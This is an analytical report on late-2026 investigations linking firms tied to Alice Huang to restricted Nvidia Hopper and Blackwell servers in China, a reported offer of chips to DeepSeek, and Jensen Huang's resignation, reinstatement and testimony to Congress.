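**Bloomberg, November 13.** A subsidiary of Longteng Zhisuan, the company Alice Huang founded and later transferred to her sister, pledged 193 servers in Shanghai as collateral. ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* (2026) breaks down Bloomberg's count:

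- 22 Dell servers with H800 chips
- 52 Super Micro servers with H100 or H200 chips
- 119 Gigabyte servers whose chips Bloomberg could not identify

Together the servers were worth 485 million yuan ($73 million). The filings recorded a separate purchase of "computing servers" for 747 million yuan in May and June 2024, without naming the models or suppliers.

The Dell servers are the best evidence of a route into China. Dell originally sold them to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was then an Nvidia cloud partner. Bloomberg learned of that purchase from a person familiar with it and matched it to the Chinese filings, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). Bloomberg could not establish how Longteng Zhisuan got the servers or whether Alice Huang took part.

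Dell said it had stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion. Singapore had arrested Aperia's chief executive that month on a charge of defrauding server suppliers, which the executive denies. Super Micro said it had not sold servers to the Chinese companies connected with the Shanghai data centre. Megaspeed, which did not supply the Dell servers, said the day before Bloomberg's report that it was reviewing its compliance with export controls.

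Reuters reported on November 25 that it had examined dozens of filings and found as many as 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment. Century Litong leased up to 512 of the servers under five agreements between May and December 2024. The other 252 items were modules that Wuhu Century Longteng pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan.

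Reuters cautioned that the records do not prove that the servers contained banned chips, or show when and how they entered the country. Nvidia, Century Litong, its owner and AVIC did not reply to Reuters. AVIC is a state-backed aviation and defence group that financed 128 of the servers through one of its companies. Reuters could not reach Alice Huang, her sister or Kang Wei.

One of the leases most likely covers restricted Hopper chips, although it does not name the model. It lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 chips, and gives their total computing power as 989 petaflops, which is about 0.97 petaflops per chip. That fits the H200, H100 and H800, which all run at about 1 petaflop with 16-bit numbers. A Blackwell Ultra would be about 2.5 times as fast, and the chips that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence in 2024 were much slower.

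The networking equipment suggests that the Shanghai site had more servers than these leases cover. An inventory listed more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards, which connect servers to one another. AI servers of this type usually have about one such card per chip, so 10,000 cards would be enough for about as many chips. If each of the 512 leased servers had eight chips, they would contain only 4,096. But some of the cards may have been spares or for storage machines.

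The New York Times reported in early December that it had reviewed hundreds of pages of filings and found nearly 400 servers at three companies in Shanghai, Anhui province and Inner Mongolia. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), The Straits Times' republished version, explains the method. The filings do not name Nvidia, but they list serial numbers for machines described as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules". Reporters looked up these numbers on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte to find out which processors were inside.

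Most of the servers had H100s or H200s. Those went to Wuhu Century Longteng and to Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng, probably the company that Bloomberg's report calls Shanghai Longjie. Many of the filings predate December 2025, when President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China. Super Micro denied doing business with the linked companies. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into the matter. Nvidia did not reply.

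### What Blackwell hardware did they find?

On November 27, Bloomberg published the first evidence of Blackwell hardware at the Shanghai site. As The Business Times reports, Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack to Shanghai Innovation Bank for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The bank's documents, submitted that month, gave the rack's serial number.

*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte would not identify the rack's first buyer, citing company policy, and said it complies with the law. Shuoyao said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". How the rack reached China is unclear.

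The loan looks too big for a single rack. In another case, 32 GB200 racks sold for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer's account of a Wall Street Journal investigation. That is about $3.1 million each, less than a quarter of Shuoyao's loan. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The collateral included more hardware. At $3.1 million per rack, $14 million would buy four or five.
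- Buyers in China pay much more because the racks are scarce and risky to import.
- The borrower overstated the rack's value.

The last of these is a real possibility, because companies in the group reportedly sold equipment to one another at large markups. A genuine serial number identifies the machine in a filing, but it does not prove that the machine is worth the stated price or is still where the borrower says it is.

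The other company in Bloomberg's report, Shanghai Kezhan, listed one GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. At the average value of the servers in Bloomberg's earlier report, about 2.5 million yuan each, the 32 H200 servers would account for 80 million yuan, so the GB200 server was probably a small part of the deal.

### Does "28" mean servers or chips?

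The New York Times found more Blackwell hardware, reporting that 28 of the servers had Blackwell processors. An AI-generated summary above the Straits Times version of the article refers to 28 Blackwell chips, but the article's figure of 28 servers is the one to use.

The newspaper does not give the number of chips in each server. With the usual eight per server, the 28 servers would hold 224 chips. If they were single trays from larger racks, with four chips per tray, they would hold only 112. If each were a complete 72-chip rack, they would hold 2,016, but the article calls them "computer servers", which normally means individual machines.

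### The numbers side by side

The chip counts for servers and modules in this table assume eight chips in each, except where a filing describes a rack or a GB200 server.

| Investigation | Company | Hardware | Chips | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, November 10 | Network around Century Litong | Mostly H100 and H200 | 240,000, as reported | At least $7.5 billion |
| Bloomberg, November 13 | Subsidiary of Longteng Zhisuan | 193 servers: H800, H100 or H200, and unidentified | About 1,500 | $73 million |
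| Reuters, November 25 | Century Litong, Wuhu Century Longteng | Up to 764 servers and modules, chip type not named | Up to about 6,100 | $270 million, plus $31 million of networking |
| Bloomberg, November 27 | Shanghai Shuoyao | One GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 Blackwell | Secured a $14 million loan |
| Bloomberg, November 27 | Shanghai Kezhan | 32 H200 servers, one GB200 server | 256 Hopper, 4 to 72 Blackwell | Part of a 90 million yuan financing |
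| The New York Times, December | Three companies, including Wuhu Century Longteng | Nearly 400 servers, 28 of them Blackwell | About 3,200, of which 224 Blackwell | Not given |

Adding up the rows would probably count some machines more than once, because the investigations drew on similar records. Wuhu Century Longteng is in both the Reuters and the New York Times findings. Bloomberg's November 13 total includes 171 servers made by Super Micro and Gigabyte, the two makes that The New York Times checked. Together with Wuhu's 252 modules, those make 423 machines, slightly more than the newspaper's whole count. Much of the hardware in that count may therefore be machines that Bloomberg and Reuters had already reported, and whose chips The New York Times then identified.

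The Reuters total may also count some servers more than once. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers to Alice Huang-Connected* (2026) points out that the values describe property covered by financing arrangements, not necessarily new spending or separate purchases. Refinancing a server would create a second record for it.

Even without any overlap, the loan records would account for only about 13,500 of the 240,000 chips, or less than 6 percent, if the unidentified 747 million yuan purchase is counted as another 300 servers. The Information's figure could still be right, because the registry covers equipment that companies used to raise money. It would miss chips they bought outright, sold to customers or kept abroad. But the 240,000 figure depends on one outlet's reporting, and it is not needed to show that the group had access to Hopper chips.

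The evidence for that access is strong. Three news organisations found servers at linked companies. Serial numbers on manufacturers' websites support the registry filings, as does a person who knew about the original sale of the Dell machines. It is harder to tell whether the group could still get Hopper chips in autumn 2026, because Century Litong's leases date from 2024, when Megaspeed and Aperia were still Nvidia partners.

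### How does this compare with what DeepSeek had?

The documented Blackwell hardware comes to between 300 and 370 chips: 224 in the servers The New York Times reported (at the usual eight per server), 72 in Shuoyao's rack and between 4 and 72 in Kezhan's server. The total is lower if The New York Times and Bloomberg counted some of the same equipment.

DeepSeek reportedly had several thousand Blackwell chips in December 2025. If that meant 3,000, the group's entire documented stock would have increased that number by only 10 to 12 percent. Even 300 of the fastest Blackwell chips would have just over a third of the combined 8-bit speed of the 2,048 Hopper chips DeepSeek used to train its breakthrough model. That many chips would be useful for experiments but would hardly make the group an important supplier.

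If all 28 servers The New York Times reported were full racks, they would hold over 2,000 chips, which is close to "several thousand". This reading is unlikely, but nobody has published the model numbers that would rule it out.

There is fairly good evidence that linked companies had some Blackwell hardware, but only weak evidence that they had enough for a major DeepSeek training run. The companies also may not have been free to offer the chips they had. Lenders had a claim on the pledged machines, so the borrowers would normally have needed the lenders' consent to sell them. Century Litong used leased servers and rented them to customers. Letting DeepSeek use machines where they stood would have been easier than handing them over.

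### Were the racks "too big to smuggle"?

Jensen Huang once argued that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. The Business Times reports that a GB300 NVL72 rack is 2 metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang put the weight at "two tons", according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's GB200 "AI Servers" Are Reportedly Being Smuggled Into China*.

A smuggler could ship a rack through a freight company, since these companies routinely move heavier machines, rather than try to carry something that large across a border unnoticed. The smuggler would mainly need a buyer in a permitted country, believable paperwork and someone willing to send the goods on. Stan reports that, according to Bloomberg, smuggled equipment often goes first to places without restrictions and passes through several hands.

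A rack can also be shipped in parts. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) also reports that the smugglers who allegedly supplied DeepSeek dismantled the servers first. Blackwell chips come in ordinary eight-chip servers as well, and the argument about weight hardly applies to those.

If Shuoyao's filing is accurate, at least one complete GB300 rack reached Shanghai, so Huang's claim was too strong, though it may still be partly right about quantity. A cluster of 5,000 chips would need about 70 such racks, with liquid cooling and enough electricity to run them. Each additional shipment would also give inspectors another chance to notice.

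### Could the group have obtained more?

Nvidia cut off Megaspeed in June 2025, when GB300 systems were only just coming to market, so Shuoyao's GB300 rack probably came through another buyer, whose name is not public. The rack suggests that linked companies could still get new Nvidia hardware after the cutoff.

A promise to DeepSeek that depends on one unknown intermediary could easily fail. Singapore's prosecution of Aperia's officers had already exposed one route, and the US government blacklisted Megaspeed less than two weeks after the DeepSeek story appeared. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia said on November 30 it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks its chips' location. If the software works, a rack sold to a data centre in Malaysia could no longer be moved to Shanghai without Nvidia finding out.

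Renting out chips abroad would have been a more realistic way to provide thousands of them. The 32 GB200 racks in the Wall Street Journal investigation contained about 2,300 Blackwell chips, more than six times the most likely total for the group. Aivres, the former Inspur subsidiary, sold the racks in a single order to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which had already lined up a client from Shanghai.

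Megaspeed's business in Southeast Asia followed a similar model, so people in the group knew how to arrange such a deal. By autumn 2026 they would have needed another company to buy the chips. The group might have acted as a broker for somebody else's data centre, which would fit the description of a plan to supply "access". No known record identifies such a data centre.

### Did any of the chips reach DeepSeek?

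There is no public evidence that they did. None of the investigations reported that DeepSeek had bought, rented or used the servers they found.

DeepSeek's absence from the loan registry is only weak evidence that it was not a customer of Century Litong. The registry records who borrowed money and what they pledged, and a company that rents time on a server would not normally appear in it. Reuters made the same point about Tencent, writing that the records did not establish that the company had bought, rented or operated the servers.

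The New York Times found servers at a linked company in Inner Mongolia, but nothing published connects those servers to DeepSeek. DeepSeek plans its gigawatt data centre in the same region and may already use other companies' facilities there. The shared location is weak evidence of a connection, because cheap power and a cold climate make Inner Mongolia one of China's main locations for data centres, and many unrelated companies keep servers there.

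## What did the report add to the case around Jensen Huang?

The DeepSeek story added a famous customer and a more tightly restricted chip to the case, but almost nothing about Jensen Huang himself. He was already facing questions about his relationship with Alice Huang and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. The story almost certainly appeared after Nvidia announced his resignation, and there is no evidence that it led to it.

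The table shows where the story falls among the main events of autumn 2026. Most of the dates up to the resignation come from Grantham-Philips (2026), *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*, an Associated Press article.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29 | The New York Times reports that Jensen Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang, and that US intelligence agencies had determined she was passing information to Beijing |
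| November 8 | The newspaper reports that the two had an affair; Nvidia's board opens an inquiry |
| November 10 | The independent directors hire outside lawyers; The Information reports on $7.5 billion of chip shipments |
| November 11 | Reports emerge of a separate affair with an Nvidia executive |
| November 12 | Nvidia announces Jensen Huang's resignation; The Information publishes the DeepSeek story |
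| November 17 | Nvidia's board sets up a committee on national security and export controls |
| November 19 | The US rule on remote access to chips takes effect |
| November 23 | The board reinstates Jensen Huang; the Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed |
| November 30 | Nvidia announces that it will require location tracking |
| December 1 | House investigators interview Jensen Huang behind closed doors |
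| December 3 | Jensen Huang testifies at a Senate hearing |

### The spying allegation

US officials told The New York Times that the Chinese government had recruited Alice Huang and that she had been sharing information with Beijing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target* (2026). A December article in The New York Times, which The Straits Times republished, named the recipient as China's Ministry of State Security. No known public document sets out the evidence for these allegations.

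China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "unsubstantiated" and a smear. Jensen Huang disputes that Alice Huang is a Chinese asset, PBS News reported, and told Congress that he had never given her secrets, according to a Straits Times headline. The New York Times could not reach her and wrote that her whereabouts were unknown. Newsweek cautioned, according to Newsroom America, that nobody has proved she was a spy or gained any advantage for Beijing.

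Passing on information and trading in chips are also different activities. Proof of one would not be proof of the other.

President Trump received a briefing on the intelligence findings about a year before the scandal and took no action, according to the Newsweek account. When reporters asked in November whether he wished he had acted sooner, he answered, "I don't think so." In December 2025 he decided to allow H200 sales to China, as Jensen Huang had urged. The date of the briefing is too vague to establish whether Trump had heard the allegation before that decision.

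### Did the DeepSeek story lead to the resignation?

Nvidia's directors kept Jensen Huang on when the affair with Alice Huang became public. On November 8, the board announced that it had confidence in him and had "no reason to believe" that the matter had compromised national security or company secrets. Three days later, reports emerged that he had also had an affair with an executive who reported directly to him. Nvidia announced his resignation the next morning.

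Nvidia's announcement gives no reason for Jensen Huang's exit. Reuters' *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed millions in AI hardware in China* (2026) attributes it to his reported affair with her. AFP's *Chinese Firm Linked to Alice Huang Acquired Banned Nvidia Chips* (2026) mentions affairs in the plural. The board had publicly backed him after the reports about Alice Huang, which suggests that the relationship with a subordinate was the immediate trigger.

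The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) appeared at 9 a.m. New York time on November 12. The Information's summary of the DeepSeek story calls Huang Nvidia's "former CEO", so someone wrote or updated it after the resignation was announced. Because it may have been updated, the wording does not completely settle whether the story or the announcement came first. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Colette Kress Interim CEO After Huang Resigns* (2026) reports that the resignation took effect on November 11, the day before the DeepSeek story, although Nvidia's announcement on November 12 described it as effective immediately.

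Nvidia's directors could have heard about the story before publication, because reporters usually ask companies for comment first. But no known source reports that the directors discussed it. They would have had more reason to worry about the November 10 story, which concerned their chief executive's own part in chip sales.

### What was new in the DeepSeek story?

The earlier allegations were mainly about Megaspeed and older chips, mostly H100s and H200s according to Tom's Hardware. The DeepSeek story differed in three ways:

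- **The customer.** The story named DeepSeek as the intended user of the chips. Megaspeed's main client, Alibaba, also develops AI models, so DeepSeek is not the only Chinese AI developer in the case. But many people in Washington see DeepSeek as the leading example of China catching up despite the export controls.
- **The chip.** The United States now allows some H200 sales to China, so part of the earlier trade involved a chip that Washington later decided China could have. Nobody can make that argument about Blackwell chips.
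- **The date.** Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If the group was offering Blackwell chips to DeepSeek in 2026, it still expected to get them from somewhere.

The public summary mentions Jensen Huang only to explain who Alice Huang is. It contains no claim that he knew about the investment or that Nvidia had agreed to provide chips for DeepSeek. On November 10, The Information reported that his rapport with Alice Huang had helped the shipments happen, a claim that matters much more to the case against him.

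### Why did the board bring him back?

Nvidia's board gave the inquiry to a committee of independent directors. On November 10, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

Less than two weeks later, the board voted unanimously to make Jensen Huang president, chief executive and a director again, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026). The headline of PBS News' *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026) is wrong that he also became chairman, because Harvey Jones, whom the board had appointed as its first chair on November 12, kept that job.

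The board said that Jensen Huang's return posed no national security risk, citing input from the US government, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). It was reasonable to ask the government, because the board's lawyers could examine emails and sales records but not what the intelligence agencies knew.

The government was not a neutral source, though, because Trump had intervened to get Jensen Huang back, arguing that his return was vital to the US economy. Outsiders cannot judge how much weight the advice deserves without knowing which agency advised the board and what it said.

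The board's conclusion also concerns only whether Jensen Huang poses a security risk as chief executive. He might pose none even if some of Nvidia's customers had sent chips to China. GeekRadar reports that the inquiry was unfinished when he returned, so his reinstatement should not be read as its final result.

On November 14, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, demanded a thorough, independent investigation (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). After Huang's reinstatement, he and the Republican chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees called the board's investigation "brief" and wrote that it did not remove the national security questions (Select Committee on the CCP, *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA*, 2026). They still wanted answers about "the mass smuggling of NVIDIA products" and the Chinese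 military's use of them.

### What did Jensen Huang tell Congress?

In an opening statement for his House interview on December 1, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had followed US export controls and national security laws. He said the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China, The Straits Times reports.

That statement describes what Nvidia believed, and it could be true even if customers did divert chips. A company that deliberately avoids finding out about a violation can still be liable for it, so investigators would need to establish what warnings Nvidia received about its customers and how it responded.

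At the Senate hearing two days later, Jensen Huang apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. A year earlier, Nvidia had called reports of smuggling through "phantom datacenters" far-fetched, and Huang had once argued that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle.

His testimony acknowledged that smuggling happens, which makes it harder to dismiss the Litong group's reported promise as physically impossible. But it isn't evidence that DeepSeek bought smuggled chips.

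Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia. This is the strongest known official statement in Nvidia's favour, but its value depends on how thoroughly the department has looked. It also does not clear other companies in the supply chain. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia chips to China. Super Micro says it is cooperating.

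Lawmakers indicated after the hearing that their own investigation would continue. Trump has also said the FBI is looking into the relationship with Alice Huang, but in mid-November it was unclear how far the FBI had got.

### Has anyone official mentioned the investment?

Neither Nvidia nor any lawmaker or US official is known to have commented publicly on the reported investment in DeepSeek. The House chairmen's November 23 statement refers to the role of Nvidia products in advancing China's AI, which could include DeepSeek, but does not name the company. Nvidia's announcements about the inquiry, the resignation and the new board committee do not mention DeepSeek either.

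The simplest explanation for lawmakers' lack of public comment on the report is that they had better-documented material, such as the loan filings that listed servers at companies linked to Alice Huang. They may also have asked about DeepSeek in the closed-door interview. Their lack of comment is therefore not evidence that the report is wrong.

### What did Nvidia and the government change?

Nvidia's new board committee oversees national security policy, export control compliance and trade risks. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. It must meet at least four times a year and will hire outside experts.

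The most useful change may be to the reporting lines. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, as well as to the chief executive on day-to-day operations. Employees worried about a customer can therefore reach the board without going through a chief executive who may be close to that customer. Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee.

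On November 30, Nvidia said it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its technology. The New York Times called this a major shift in how the company enforces export restrictions. How much it would have helped in DeepSeek's case depends on what the Litong group was offering:

| Possible arrangement | Would location tracking reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Moving servers from Malaysia to a data centre in China | Yes, if the software works and nobody disables it |
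| Letting DeepSeek use servers in Malaysia over a network | No, because the servers would stay where Nvidia expected them to be |
| Using servers that were already in China | Only if Nvidia could add the software to machines it had already sold |

Tracking would therefore need to be combined with checks on who uses the servers. Also, the announced requirement applies to overseas buyers, so it might not cover the Chinese-owned companies that buy Nvidia chips in California.

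The government's new remote access rule, which also limits shipments to Singapore and Malaysia, addresses part of this gap. But the Commerce Department was working on the rule before the DeepSeek story, so the story cannot have prompted it.

The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang. But no known bill, government inquiry or shipment limit cites the reported investment in DeepSeek.

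### Did Nvidia break the rules, or were the rules too weak?

Critics of Nvidia can point to many warning signs. Megaspeed grew extremely fast, served Chinese customers and had an executive who was close to Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list only after US investigators had asked for its sales records. Restricted chips, including some Blackwell hardware, have since turned up in China at companies linked to the same family. On this view, Nvidia had strong commercial reasons not to check too closely where its chips were going.

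Nvidia defends itself by saying it sold chips to customers that were allowed to buy them. It does not control every later sale, since servers often pass through distributors and other middlemen before they reach a data centre. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the investigators' request. Jensen Huang still opposes a ban on selling advanced chips to China, but he told the House that "national security must set the boundaries".

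These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because Nvidia could have followed rules that failed to do what Congress and the Commerce Department wanted. Until November 19, for example, the export controls generally did not stop Chinese AI developers from renting chips abroad that they could not import.

The main disagreement is over what Nvidia knew. If Chinese cloud companies settled their orders with Nvidia before Megaspeed bought the chips, as Caixin's documents suggest, Nvidia knew that some of the chips were for Chinese users. But those users could have been renting the chips lawfully, so this wouldn't show that Nvidia knew about smuggling. To show that Nvidia broke the law, investigators would probably need evidence that it expected particular servers to end up in China.

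The DeepSeek story gives critics another reason to think the controls were easy to get around. It does not help them show what Nvidia knew, because nothing in the public summary connects the company to the offer.
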